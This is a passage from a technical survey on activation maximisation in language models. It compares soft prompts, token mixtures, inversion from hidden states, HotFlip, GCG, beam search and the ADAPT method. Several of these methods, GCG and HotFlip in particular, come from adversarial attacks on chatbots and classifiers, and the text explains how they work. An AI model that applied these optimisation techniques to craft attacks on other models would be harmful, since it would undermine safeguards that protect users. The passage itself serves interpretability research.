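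Even a vector that lies close to a word may not have the same effect as that word. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on the large version of GPT-2, adding a penalty on the distance between the prompt and some irrelevant text, such as the instructions for a different task or a random sentence. Across 62 such texts, the nearest words usually matched the irrelevant text almost completely, with a word overlap of at least 94 per cent on four of the five tasks. On average, accuracy fell by about 2 per cent or less. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, it fell from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent. The nearest words could therefore form a sentence unrelated to what the vectors did. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts, and much harder to produce with prompts of only four tokens.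 These results mean that the nearest words cannot be treated as an explanation without further tests, though they don't show how often an ordinary search ends at a misleading vector, because the study looked for such vectors deliberately.

After an ordinary search, the nearest word may still be the starting word. *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings*, a forum post, describes an experiment with the sentence "The animal that says bark is a ____" and ModernBERT-large, a recent relative of BERT. The aim was to adjust the embeddings until the model made the same predictions as it does when "neigh" replaces "bark". The search succeeded quickly. After 500 steps the vector for "bark" had moved by 0.8, although the distance from "bark" to "neigh" is about 2.5, and even after 10,000 steps its nearest token was still "bark". It had moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other token, but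 the cosine between its movement and the direction of "neigh" was only about 0.3. A search from random vectors also reached the target without changing any vector's nearest token. On Llama 3.2 1B the nearest tokens did change, but to nonsense.

According to the post, good solutions lie close to every starting point. Ten tokens give the optimiser thousands of numbers to adjust, far more than it needs to satisfy one prediction, so changing them all slightly is enough. This problem should be worse for a single unit, because the objective is then a single number.

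*Language Model Features* reports a test of embedding ascent on much larger models, versions of Llama with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Searches for neuron 2,000 in the first layer gave "called called called called called", and those for neuron 2,001 gave "ItemItemItemItemItem". All three models gave the same texts, which the article presents as surprising. An untrained Llama model gave them too, so they cannot reflect anything the models learned. The first three neurons gave Llama's markers for an unknown word, the start of a text and the end of a text, which are the first three entries in its vocabulary. This is another sign that something was wrong with the procedure, since the texts seem to depend on the neuron's number instead of its function.

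The same article also compares exhaustive search with gradient descent on the smallest GPT-2. Trying all 50,257 tokens as one-token inputs took about two seconds, and the tokens that most activated the first four outputs of the first layer were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View". Gradient descent on the embedding instead gave "for", "im", "G" and "$". There is therefore no reason to use gradients for one-token texts, but an exhaustive search of two-token texts would need 2.5 billion runs of the model.

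### Mixtures of tokens

The alternative to optimising a free vector is to optimise a choice of tokens from the start. We can write a text as a matrix X with a one-hot vector for each position, then let the entries take values between 0 and 1. Each position then holds a mixture of tokens, such as 70 per cent "green" and 30 per cent "red". At the end, we keep the token with the largest weight at each position. Poerner and colleagues tried three versions of this idea, with the second and third each meant to fix a defect in the one before.

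The simplest version runs gradient ascent directly on X. The weights can then become very large or negative. A position with a weight of 40 on "green" and −25 on "red" is nothing like the one-hot vectors the network was trained on. Baeumel and colleagues left their weights unconstrained, so their vectors could end up anywhere.

A softmax removes this freedom. The optimiser now changes a list of scores x, and the weights are

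qᵥ = exp(xᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(xᵤ),

which are always positive and add up to 1. The resulting vector is an average of real embeddings and cannot leave the region they enclose. But nothing favours a clear winner. The optimum may be a smooth mixture of hundreds of tokens, and the token with the largest weight may contribute little to the activation.

Gumbel-softmax adds a temperature τ and some random noise. The weights become

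p = softmax((log q + g) / τ),

where each token's noise is g = −log(−log u), and u is a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. To see what the temperature does, ignore the noise and take three tokens with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | about 0 |

At a temperature of 1 the mixture stays as it is, and at 0.1 it is almost a single token. The search starts at a high temperature, so that the optimiser can explore mixtures, and then lowers it slowly, which is called annealing. By the end the mixture is nearly identical to the token with the largest weight, so converting it into text should reduce the unit's activation only slightly.

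The formula for the noise gives token 1 the highest noisy score in 60 per cent of draws, token 2 in 30 per cent and token 3 in 10 per cent, the same probabilities as drawing a token at random according to q. Less likely tokens therefore sometimes score highest during the optimisation. Unlike an actual random draw, the formula has a gradient with respect to the scores, so the optimiser can still use the result to adjust them.

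Baeumel and colleagues object to forcing the result into words because this excludes the inputs between words where a neuron's activation is highest. But for someone who wants a text to read, producing words is the purpose of the method. The more serious question is whether the method finds texts that strongly activate the neuron.

### A success on a small network

Poerner and colleagues tested the method on Imaginet, a network with two parts that share their word embeddings. One part predicts the next word of an image caption, and the other predicts the visual features of the scene the caption describes. Each part is a GRU with 1,024 hidden units. They trained the network on 566,435 captions, then searched for five-word texts. Their targets were groups of hidden units and 160 randomly chosen neurons in the projection layers, which produce the network's outputs.

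Free embeddings, raw weights and the plain softmax all did poorly, but Gumbel-softmax beat corpus search. Poerner and colleagues compared the two methods with paired t-tests, which take the difference in activation for each target and ask whether the average difference could be due to chance. The t statistic is that average divided by its estimated error:

| Targets | Size of t |
|---|---|
| Next-word part, outputs | 33.6 |
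| Visual part, outputs | 23.5 |
| Next-word part, groups of hidden units | 21.7 |
| Visual part, groups of hidden units | 14.1 |

For samples of this size, a value above about 3.5 is significant at the 0.001 level, so the advantage was real. These statistics don't measure its size. In the seven pairs of texts printed in the paper, the optimised text's activation is 16 to 43 per cent higher than the best corpus example's. One neuron in the visual part had an activation of 48.4 on the corpus text "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" and 64.5 on the optimised text "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas". The misspelling comes from the network's own vocabulary.

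We should not expect the same success for units deep inside a large model, because the 160 individual targets were outputs of the network. In the next-word part, each target was the score of a word. The comparison also doesn't show why Gumbel-softmax did better than the plain softmax, because Gumbel-softmax adds both the noise and the falling temperature.

### Unreliable results on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same method to neurons of BERT in 2020. They made the task easier by starting each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. Since the optimiser could change the words freely, it should have at least matched its starting point. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned into gibberish. Many other runs ended with a lower activation than they started with. Changing a single word worked more often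 than changing a whole sentence, but not always. Letting the optimiser change BERT's start and end markers made the search fail completely. The article gives no success rates, so we can't say how unreliable the method was, but Bäuerle and Wexler did not consider it to be working.

They then looked for the cause by following single runs in which only one word could change. For one neuron and sentence, they tried every word in the vocabulary and found that "hands" produced the highest activation. During annealing, however, "hands" had a very low weight in the mixture and never recovered. By the end, the only candidates left were the fragments "##pile", "##gas" and "##gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

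An invented example shows how a search can discard the best token even though the gradient is correct at every step. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with the embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4), and a unit whose activation is the smaller of the two numbers it receives, min(e₁, e₂). The best token is C, with an activation of 0.4, since A and B both give 0. The search starts with equal weights:

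| Weights on A, B and C | Mixed embedding | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | (0.47, 0.47) | 0.47 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 |

If c is the weight on C, and A and B split the rest evenly, the activation is 0.5 − 0.1c. Any weight on C lowers the activation, so gradient ascent removes C and arrives at an even mixture of A and B. This is the best mixture, but no token corresponds to it. When the temperature falls, the search does not return to C. The mixture has to sharpen towards A or B, and the activation drops from 0.5 to 0.

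The reason it does not return lies in the softmax. Let rᵥ be the rate at which the activation rises with the weight of token v, and let r̄ be the average of these rates over the current mixture. The gradient with respect to that token's score is then

pᵥ(rᵥ − r̄),

apart from a factor that depends on the temperature. The weight pᵥ multiplies everything else, so a token that has lost nearly all its weight gets almost no push, however good it would be. In the example, suppose that the weights have reached 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, with 0.001 left on C. The push towards C is then about 0.0003 and the push towards B is about 0.09. The noise in Gumbel-softmax could rescue C by putting it ahead by chance, but this happens in only about one draw in a thousand.

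Bäuerle and Wexler found another obstacle in a neuron that responded strongly to the word "for". None of the tokens whose embeddings were nearest to that of "for" was among the thirty words that most activated the neuron. A gradient can lead the search to a peak only if the activation starts to rise some distance away from it. If the activation rises only very close to "for", the gradient at a mixture that contains little of that word may not point towards it.

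Bäuerle and Wexler also suggested that BERT is simply a more complex network than the one Poerner and colleagues used. This may be true, but the targets also differed, since Poerner and colleagues mostly maximised outputs and Bäuerle and Wexler maximised neurons inside the network. The evidence does not show which difference mattered more.

### Matching a whole vector instead of one number

Bäuerle and Wexler's method did much better at reproducing a layer's activations than at maximising activations. They ran a sentence through BERT, stored all the activations of one layer, and then optimised a random sentence of the same length to reproduce them. This recovered many of the original words, especially when the target was an early layer. For some later layers, it replaced "duties", "include" and "sites" with the related words "interests", "reflect" and "venues". Their program therefore had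 no basic fault, and following a gradient could produce real words in BERT if the target contained enough information.

Later research helps explain why recovering a model's input from its internal vectors is easier than maximising a neuron. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under conditions that standard language models meet, different texts always produce different sequences of internal vectors. A search for the text that produced a given sequence therefore has exactly one correct answer. Maximising a neuron has no such guarantee, and the best solution can be a vector that matches no text.

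Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, optimised free embeddings and snapped them to tokens only at the end, the same method that had failed on BERT's neurons. They used the smallest GPT-2 and assumed access to its last-layer vector at every position. Working from left to right, they optimised one free vector at each position until the model reproduced the stored vector. Both vectors had 768 numbers, so the target contained as many numbers as the optimiser could adjust. The method recovered up to 97.5 per cent of ten-token texts exactly.

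Even so, they could not rely on the nearest token, so the program tested the nearest candidates one by one and kept the first that reproduced the stored vector. With up to 2,000 candidates and 1,000 optimisation steps per token, exact recovery was 66.9 per cent. Allowing 10,000 candidates and 2,000 steps raised this to 97.5 per cent. Most errors involved common function words in crowded parts of the embedding space, which fits what Bäuerle and Wexler had seen with "for". Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm checks a real token after every optimisation step and rules it out if it is wrong. In a comparison on the same 100 texts, it recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token, against 17.8 seconds or more for the method with a single snap.

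*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) also improved the mixture approach with SODA, a method that recovers a text from a model's output scores alone. SODA optimises softmax mixtures, as Poerner and colleagues did, but adds no noise and keeps the temperature low throughout instead of gradually lowering it. After every step, it takes the leading token at each position and tests the resulting text. It also multiplies all the token scores by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which pulls the mixture back towards equal weights. Every 50 steps it clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients, and every 1,500 steps it starts again from new random scores. Pulling the scores back probably helps with the problem that Bäuerle and Wexler found, because a token's lead shrinks unless the gradient keeps renewing it, and tokens that have fallen behind can more easily regain the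 lead.

On a model with 33 million parameters, SODA recovered 79.5 per cent of random texts of one to ten tokens from the scores for a single next token. Without the pull towards equal weights the figure fell to 20.0 per cent, and without clearing the optimiser's memory it fell to 44.2 per cent. Plain gradient descent on embeddings recovered 24.6 per cent. SODA also works on larger models, at least for short texts:

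| Exact recovery by text length | 1 token | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (33 million parameters) | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 100% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 100% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0% |

Here too the program can check whether it has succeeded, because the correct text reproduces the scores exactly. Someone maximising a neuron's activation can't use such a test to decide when to stop, because they don't know the highest possible activation. We therefore can't infer from these figures that SODA would find good texts for a single unit.

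### The move to real tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, searched for prompts that make a language model produce a chosen word. They optimised embeddings, but added a regulariser and repeatedly forced the vectors back towards real tokens. They reported that this reliably produced the chosen word. That is one of the better results for a continuous method, although the target was an output rather than an internal unit, and they did not compare their method with others.

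Their project became better known for a side discovery about nearest tokens. When they grouped GPT's token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, a few strange strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", kept appearing. They suspected that these strings had hardly occurred in the models' training text. Many of the strings lie close to the average of all the embeddings, which creates a further problem for snapping. An even mixture of many tokens also lies near that average, so its nearest token could be one of these strings even if the string contributes nothing to the activation.

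Another method from this period, PEZ, keeps a free vector but computes the gradient at the nearest real token. It applies the resulting step to the free vector, then repeats the process. The model therefore processes only real tokens, while many small steps can still add up to a change of token. PEZ's results have varied. When Patel and colleagues trained prompts for a yes-or-no reading task on T5-small, free vectors reached an accuracy of 62 per cent, but PEZ reached only 38 per cent, the same as using no prompt.

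Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), published in 2023 for attacks on chatbots, replaced these methods for activation maximisation. It uses gradients only to propose swaps between real tokens. Thompson and colleagues built their search on GCG because it had consistently succeeded in such attacks, and because snapping optimised embeddings to real tokens could lose most of the activation. They thought optimising embeddings was still difficult, though they acknowledged that recent work on attacks might be solving the problem.

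Some later evidence favours continuous methods over GCG. When Skapars and colleagues gave several methods similar amounts of computing time to recover texts from output scores, GCG succeeded in 11.8 per cent of cases, PEZ in 14.1 per cent and SODA in 79.5 per cent. When the methods had only the generated text to work from, SODA's success rate fell to 3.6 per cent and GCG's to 1.7 per cent. Continuous methods may therefore be worth testing again on neurons and latents. The 2026 comparison by Cardoso and colleagues does not show how well they would work there, because all four methods in it search among real tokens.

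## Gradient-guided search among real tokens

A search that only considers real texts doesn't need to convert its result back into words, but there are too many possible token swaps to test them all at every step. The gradient from one backward pass gives an estimate of every swap's effect, so the program runs the model only on a small sample of the swaps with the best estimates.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

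The estimate follows from the one-hot form of the embedding step. Take one position in the text and let x be its one-hot vector, with an entry xᵥ for each token v in the vocabulary. The model turns x into the embedding

e = Σᵥ xᵥ e(v),

where e(v) is the embedding of token v. The unit's activation f depends on x only through e. By the chain rule, f therefore changes with the entry xᵥ at the rate

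g(v) = e(v) · ∇f,

where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the embedding at that position. The forecast for a whole swap, g(new) − g(old), therefore becomes

change in f ≈ (e(new) − e(old)) · ∇f.

Most of the computation goes into finding ∇f, which has 2,304 entries at each position for Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying them by the embedding matrix gives an estimate for each of Gemma's 256,000 tokens. Because the estimate is linear, it is biased by embedding length. If two embeddings point the same way and one is twice as long, its entry g(v) is twice as large, whether or not the activation keeps rising that far.

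*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the estimate to mislead a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them by topic. The classifier gave a story about the Soweto township a 57 per cent probability of being world news. After the last letter of "mood" was changed to a "P", it gave the story a 95 per cent probability of being science and technology. Estimating the best change took one forward pass and one backward pass. Testing every change exactly would have taken a forward pass for every letter of the alphabet at every position in the story.

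### Why the estimate needs checking

An invented unit shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose that embeddings have two numbers, e₁ and e₂, and that the activation is

f = 2e₁ − e₂ − 2.6e₁².

The current token has the embedding (0, 1), so f = −1. The gradient there is (2, −1), since the squared term is flat at e₁ = 0. Two other tokens are available:

| New token | Estimated gain | Real activation | Real gain |
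|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +3 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | +1.8 | 0.15 | +1.15 |

Both swaps help, but the estimate puts them in the wrong order. The squared term, which the gradient at the current token does not capture at all, subtracts 2.6 for the far token and 0.65 for the near one. Running the model on both candidates shows which is better. If the search moves to that token and computes the gradient again, it gets (−0.6, −1), and the estimated gain from then moving to (1, 0) is −0.1. The real change would be −0.75, so the new estimate at least has the right sign.

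*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) took smaller steps to reduce the error. It searched for glitch tokens, which a model fails to repeat when asked, by maximising the model's uncertainty about its next token. It estimated this uncertainty only for the 32 tokens whose embeddings were nearest to the current one, then ran the model on the 8 with the highest estimates. With the same number of tests, it found about 10 per cent more glitch tokens than two earlier methods did. Neither of those methods used gradients, so the comparison doesn't show whether a shortlist of neighbours works better than one drawn from the whole vocabulary.

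A search that moves only between neighbouring tokens may not work well for a unit inside a model. Bäuerle and Wexler studied a neuron that responds to the word "for" but not strongly to that word's nearest neighbours. Such a search could therefore pass close to the right token without the activation rising. The alternative is to accept a poor estimate from the gradient and test more candidates.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

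GCG takes this second course. Applied to a unit, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a text of fixed length, either random or chosen by the researcher.
2. Run the model on the text, read the unit's activation, and backpropagate to the one-hot vectors.
3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the highest g(v). There is no need to subtract g(old) here, because it is the same for every candidate at a given position.
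4. Make a batch of new texts. Each is a copy of the current text in which one token, at a random position, gives way to a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on every new text and read the unit's real activation.
6. Continue from the text with the highest activation, and return to step 2.

Thompson et al. and Cardoso et al. both used a shortlist of 512 tokens for each position and made 32 new texts at a time. A ten-token text for Gemma allows 2.56 million swaps. The gradient reduces these to 5,120, and the program tests 32 of them. Drawing the 32 at random helps avoid repeating failed swaps. If a step changes little, the estimates also change little, so a program that always tested the swaps with the best estimates would keep testing the same ones.

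The procedure is greedy because it keeps only the best text in each batch. In the version that Thompson and colleagues describe, step 6 chooses only among the new texts, so the activation falls whenever all of them are worse than the current one. This gives the search some chance of escaping a dead end, but it also means that the program should store the best text found so far.

GCG can also optimise for a more complicated internal target than one unit. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, started from a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector was the average difference between activations on German texts and on their English counterparts, and adding it made the model answer in German. With the vector added, Akar recorded the activations at four layers, then used GCG to try to find a string of tokens that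 would produce the same activations when placed after the user's prompt. The resulting strings reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly and also worked on new prompts and other models.

This supports the idea that swapping real tokens can steer a model's internal state, but the test was lenient. A plain request to answer in German would also change the language, so a German answer does not prove a close match with the target activations. The target also specified whole vectors at several layers, which were easier to match than single units even for the continuous methods.

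### How well the gradient predicts gains

Cardoso and colleagues measured how much the gradient contributes to GCG's success. They took 50 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and, for each, the most and least successful of six GCG searches. They generated 128 new swaps from the texts these searches had visited. Half came from the gradient shortlist, which they had doubled to 1,024 tokens. For the other half, they drew tokens with a high probability under the model at that position. They ran the model on all the swaps, kept those that raised the activation, and looked up their gradient ranks.

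A token near the bottom of the shortlist was about as likely to help as one near the top, but the rare large gains were concentrated among the top ranks. The gradient is therefore useful for finding large gains, but it seldom distinguishes swaps that help a little from those that don't help.

The gradient can still be useful despite the even spread within the shortlist, because the 1,024 tokens there are already the 0.4 per cent of Gemma's vocabulary that it ranks highest. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, successful swaps were more common among the tokens that the gradient ranked highly. The gradient seems to be useful for narrowing hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred, and much less useful for choosing among those. The finding about large gains also suggests that GCG could draw more often from the top of its shortlist, although nobody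 in this comparison tried it.

Among the likely tokens, by contrast, many successful swaps ranked near the top, but others clustered near the very bottom, where GCG would never have considered them. The tokens at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting marks. Likely tokens may not be evenly spread over the ranks, so the gradient's errors may explain only part of this pattern. Even so, the low-ranked swaps did raise the activation, and a search that relies on the gradient alone would miss them.

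### Starting texts and luck

A noisy estimate matters more because searches don't all end at the same text. Thompson and colleagues found that searches often got stuck at a text that no available swap improved, so they restarted their search every 30 steps, keeping only one of the texts it was working on.

Cardoso and colleagues separated the influence of the starting text from that of chance. They first built a set of 50 latents, weighted towards difficult ones. To measure a latent's difficulty, they averaged the activation that GCG reached over all steps of six searches, divided this by the activation of the best corpus example, and took the inverse. A latent whose searches averaged a quarter of the corpus activation therefore had a difficulty of 4. They then ran six new searches for each latent, three from a text the model had written and three from random tokens.

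Three searches with the same settings and starting text often reached very different activations, though they differed only in their random choice of swaps. The median gap between the best and the worst of the three was 20 per cent of the activation of the best corpus example.

The starting text also mattered. Text written by the model led to higher activations than a random string in 62 per cent of configurations. However, the experiment compared only these two texts, which Cardoso and colleagues had picked because they had the highest and lowest average results among six starting texts in an earlier run. The experiment shows that some starting texts work better than others across many latents, but a different random string might have done as well as the model-written text.

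For the same computing time, several short GCG searches from different starting texts work better than one long search, unless the activation is still rising when the search stops.

### Words that span two tokens

Some dead ends come from the way tokens divide words. Imagine a unit that responds to walruses in a model whose vocabulary has no token for "walrus", only the pieces "wal" and "rus". The search has reached a text of two tokens, "grey seal", on which the unit is slightly active:

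| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| grey + seal | 2 |
| wal + seal | 1 |
| grey + rus | 0 |
| wal + rus | 9 |

Replacing "grey" with "wal" lowers the activation by 1, and replacing "seal" with "rus" lowers it by 2, but making both changes raises it by 7. So a search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements will stay at "grey seal".

A better estimate of single swaps would not help, because each swap on its own really does lower the activation. The gain comes entirely from combining them, and the gradient at "grey seal" contains no information about the combination. Adding the two separate effects would predict a loss of 3. Testing every pair of adjacent swaps is also impractical, because a ten-token text has about 590 billion of them with Gemma's vocabulary.

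The problem is common because vocabularies contain only a small share of words as single tokens. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, checked about half a million English words against the vocabulary of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and found that only about 10,000 were single tokens. Most of the others are rare, but a unit may respond to a rare name or technical term.

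Their search tried to make sentences harder to translate by swapping tokens, and one run shows a similar difficulty. The original sentence began "The Iraq Study Group presented its report". Within a few steps, "presented" became "banad", then "magasind", then "frontd". The search kept the final "d" and replaced only what came before it, so it did not reach another English verb during this stage.

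Kalikman and colleagues avoided this in a second version of their method, which replaces single-token words only with other single-token words. Words that span several tokens stay fixed. This restriction is a serious drawback for studying a unit, because the text that most excites the unit may contain one of the excluded words or no English words at all.

### Beam search

Beam search can get past the walrus problem because it keeps many texts at once and builds them up from left to right. It does not need gradients. The version that Cardoso and colleagues tested, BEAST, works as follows:

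1. Begin with a set of very short texts, called the beam.
2. For each text in the beam, draw several tokens that the model considers likely to come next, and append each of them to a copy of the text.
3. Run the model on all these longer texts and read the unit's activation at the last token.
4. Keep the texts with the highest activations as the new beam, discard the others, and go back to step 2 until the texts are long enough.

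Each forward pass gives both the unit's activation and the model's next-token predictions. This saves computation, which allows a much wider search. In each round, Cardoso and colleagues kept 128 texts and extended each in 32 ways, producing 4,096 candidates.

In the invented example, a text ending in "wal" has an activation of only 1. But if it is among the best 128, the search keeps it for the next round, where the model is likely to propose "rus" as the next token. Keeping weaker texts for a while makes this two-step improvement possible. Ebrahimi and colleagues had already combined this approach with gradients. They kept ten texts at a time and caused more misclassifications than with a greedy search, especially when they counted only high-confidence errors.

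BEAST cannot revise a token once it has added it, and it rarely proposes tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If a unit responds most to a strange sequence, such as two phrases that nobody would write together, the search may never try it. GCG has neither limitation. The results of Cardoso and colleagues suggest that the two methods fail on different latents, with GCG stronger in early layers and beam search somewhat stronger in the last ones.

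### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT, which uses beam search to find good starting texts and then improves them by swapping tokens.

ADAPT finds its starting texts with three separate beam searches, each beginning from its own set of single tokens. The searches insert tokens in the middle of a text as well as appending them to the end. Texts grow with every round, but longer texts are not always better, so ADAPT takes the best texts from all rounds. A six-token text may start the next stage alongside a ten-token one.

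The main stage lasts 25 steps. At each step, the program changes the texts using either a GCG swap or a logit swap, chosen with equal probability. The GCG swap uses a shortlist of 512 tokens. The logit swap does not use the gradient, and draws the new token from tokens to which the model assigns high probability at that position. If a text is still too short, the program inserts the likely token instead of replacing one.

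The two swaps complement each other because logit swaps can propose the punctuation marks that the gradient undervalues, and GCG swaps can propose tokens that the model would rarely predict. Logit swaps also take less compute because they need no backward pass, so ADAPT works on 20 texts before a logit swap, compared with 10 before a GCG swap.

**Groups.** The program keeps the texts from each of the three beam searches in a separate group. Otherwise, the descendants of one successful text would soon replace all the others, and most of them would be nearly identical. Near-copies are easy to produce because a vocabulary can contain several tokens for the same word. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested a reward model, a network that scores how good an answer is, on a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Two different tokens that both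 read "wonder" scored 4.094, and "WONDER" scored 4.031. A search that kept only the three best texts could end up with three versions of one word.

**Slots.** After each step, ADAPT decides which texts to keep. Each group has two guaranteed slots, which hold its best texts so far. That accounts for 6 texts, and the remaining 4 or 14 places are free slots for which candidates from all groups compete. What counts there is the improvement over the group's previous best rather than the activation itself. An invented case shows the difference:

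| Candidate | Activation | Group's previous best | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From group A | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| From group B | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| From group C | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The candidate from group C goes first, although its activation is a third of that of group A's candidate. A group that has just begun to improve can thus get more texts. To stop one group from taking all the free slots, ADAPT limits each to twice its proportional share of them. The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from this description, since it fills the free slots by plain score. Users can also choose a step after which the groups merge and all texts compete directly.

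**A late penalty.** ADAPT includes a penalty on unnatural text, but it is weak at first so as not to obstruct the search. Its weight at step t is

λₜ = λₘₐₓ / (1 + exp(−s(t − tₘᵢd))),

where tₘᵢd is the step at which it rises fastest and s sets how steep the rise is. Cardoso and colleagues set the maximum weight, λₘₐₓ, to 3. If tₘᵢd were 15 and s were 0.5, the weight would be 0.02 at step 5, 1.5 at step 15 and 2.98 at step 25.

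The program takes the amount by which the text's cross-entropy (the model's average surprise at each token) exceeds a threshold, multiplies it by this weight, and subtracts the resulting penalty from the activation. If the threshold is 6, a text with an activation of 30 and a cross-entropy of 9 loses very little at step 5, but by step 25 its score has fallen to about 21. The search can therefore build on an odd text early on, but later a more natural text with an activation of 25 would replace it.

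ADAPT reached higher activations than GCG on about 70 per cent of latents. Some of this advantage could come from testing more texts, because ADAPT's beam searches produce at least 960 candidates a round, while six parallel GCG searches produce at most 192 a step. But BEAST produced 4,096 and still did worse than ADAPT, so the number of candidates can't fully explain the advantage. The experiments on gradients and starting texts give reasons for the design, but Cardoso and colleagues did not run ADAPT with one part removed at a time. We therefore don't know whether the groups and slots contribute much, or whether ordinary GCG with a good starting text would do nearly as well.

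### Gradient swaps inside a beam

The method that Kalikman and colleagues published in August 2026 combines the two searches more closely. It keeps a beam of 50 texts throughout, but makes new candidates by gradient-guided swaps instead of by appending words. They tried to minimise the output of Sentinel, a network that predicts how well a text will translate. The search starts from a real sentence. At each step, the program shortlists 200 combinations of position and token and makes 64 candidates from each text in the beam, about 3,200 in total.

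Several details of this program address the problems described above. It favours changing positions where the gradient is large, whereas GCG picks the position uniformly at random. It also freezes any position that it changed in the last two steps, so that it can't keep switching the same word back and forth. When it selects the next beam, it includes 15 random candidates alongside the best ones, so a text such as "wal seal" may stay in the beam even if its score is poor.

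The original sentences had an average Sentinel score of 0.29. The version that swaps only whole words lowered it to 0.02, usually by replacing one to three words. When Kalikman and colleagues asked the language model Qwen 2.5 to make each sentence harder to translate by replacing two words, the score fell only to 0.18. This smaller drop is unsurprising because Qwen had no access to Sentinel. The whole-word results show that a few well-chosen swaps can change an output score substantially, even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words and additional terms in the objective that favour grammatical text.

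An output score for a whole sentence is probably an easier target than an SAE latent. Almost any word can make a sentence slightly harder to translate, so the search gets useful information at every step. But a latent that responds to one rare token may stay at zero until that token appears. Kalikman and colleagues did not apply their method to internal units or compare it with plain GCG. Freezing recent positions and keeping a few random texts would be easy to add to ADAPT, and testing both on the difficult latents from the last layers could show whether they help.

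## Keeping the text readable

GCG compares texts by their activation alone, and its results usually mix several languages and scripts with punctuation and fragments of words. To get readable text, most researchers subtract an easily computed penalty for improbable text from the activation. It is unclear whether readable texts help anyone understand a unit, and the two groups that have studied this most closely disagree.

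### Why the search returns gibberish

Readable texts are extremely rare among all possible texts. Thompson and colleagues measured how well Pythia-12B predicts 12-token passages from the Pile, the large collection of writing it was trained on. Their figures imply that the model is on average about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely ones. That makes roughly 40¹², or 10¹⁹, plausible 12-token texts out of the 10⁵⁶ possible with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, or about one in 10³⁷. Unless a unit responds to almost nothing but ordinary language, the text that activates it most will be gibberish.

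Many of the tokens in such a text also have little to do with the target. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to search for strings that lead a model to the same predictions as an ordinary sentence. They trained one small model on simple children's stories with whole words as tokens, so that the strings would contain no word fragments. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." the search found 20 tokens that begin with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and end with "dancers" and a full stop. They then removed one token at a time and measured how far the model's predictions moved (0 means no change). Removing the full stop moved them by 16.2 and removing "Bee" by 2.8, but no other token moved them by more than 0.74. The objective doesn't favour ordinary words over strange ones at positions that hardly matter,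 so the search fills them with whatever token once gave a slight advantage.

Compared with ordinary sentences, the strings also contained more tokens that are rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the model has learned too little about such tokens, which may make their gradients larger.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, describe the general problem as a missing prior. They searched for questions that would lead a model to a given answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the question q lies behind the answer a is proportional to

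P(a | q) · P(q).

A search that maximises only P(a | q), the probability of answer a given question q, ignores how likely anyone is to ask q, so it returns strings that nobody would write. A search for the highest activation also ignores how likely anyone is to write the text.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model can supply the missing probability, usually in the form of the text's cross-entropy. For a text t of n tokens,

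CE(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it, and the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose that a text has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their surprises are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, and the cross-entropy is the average, 2.30. Perplexity is exp(CE), here 10, and it has a simple meaning: the model is as surprised as if it had been choosing among 10 equally likely tokens each time. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), a paper on measuring whether messages keep their meaning in transmission, uses the same formulas but calls perplexity a weak proxy for fluency, and warns that a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning.

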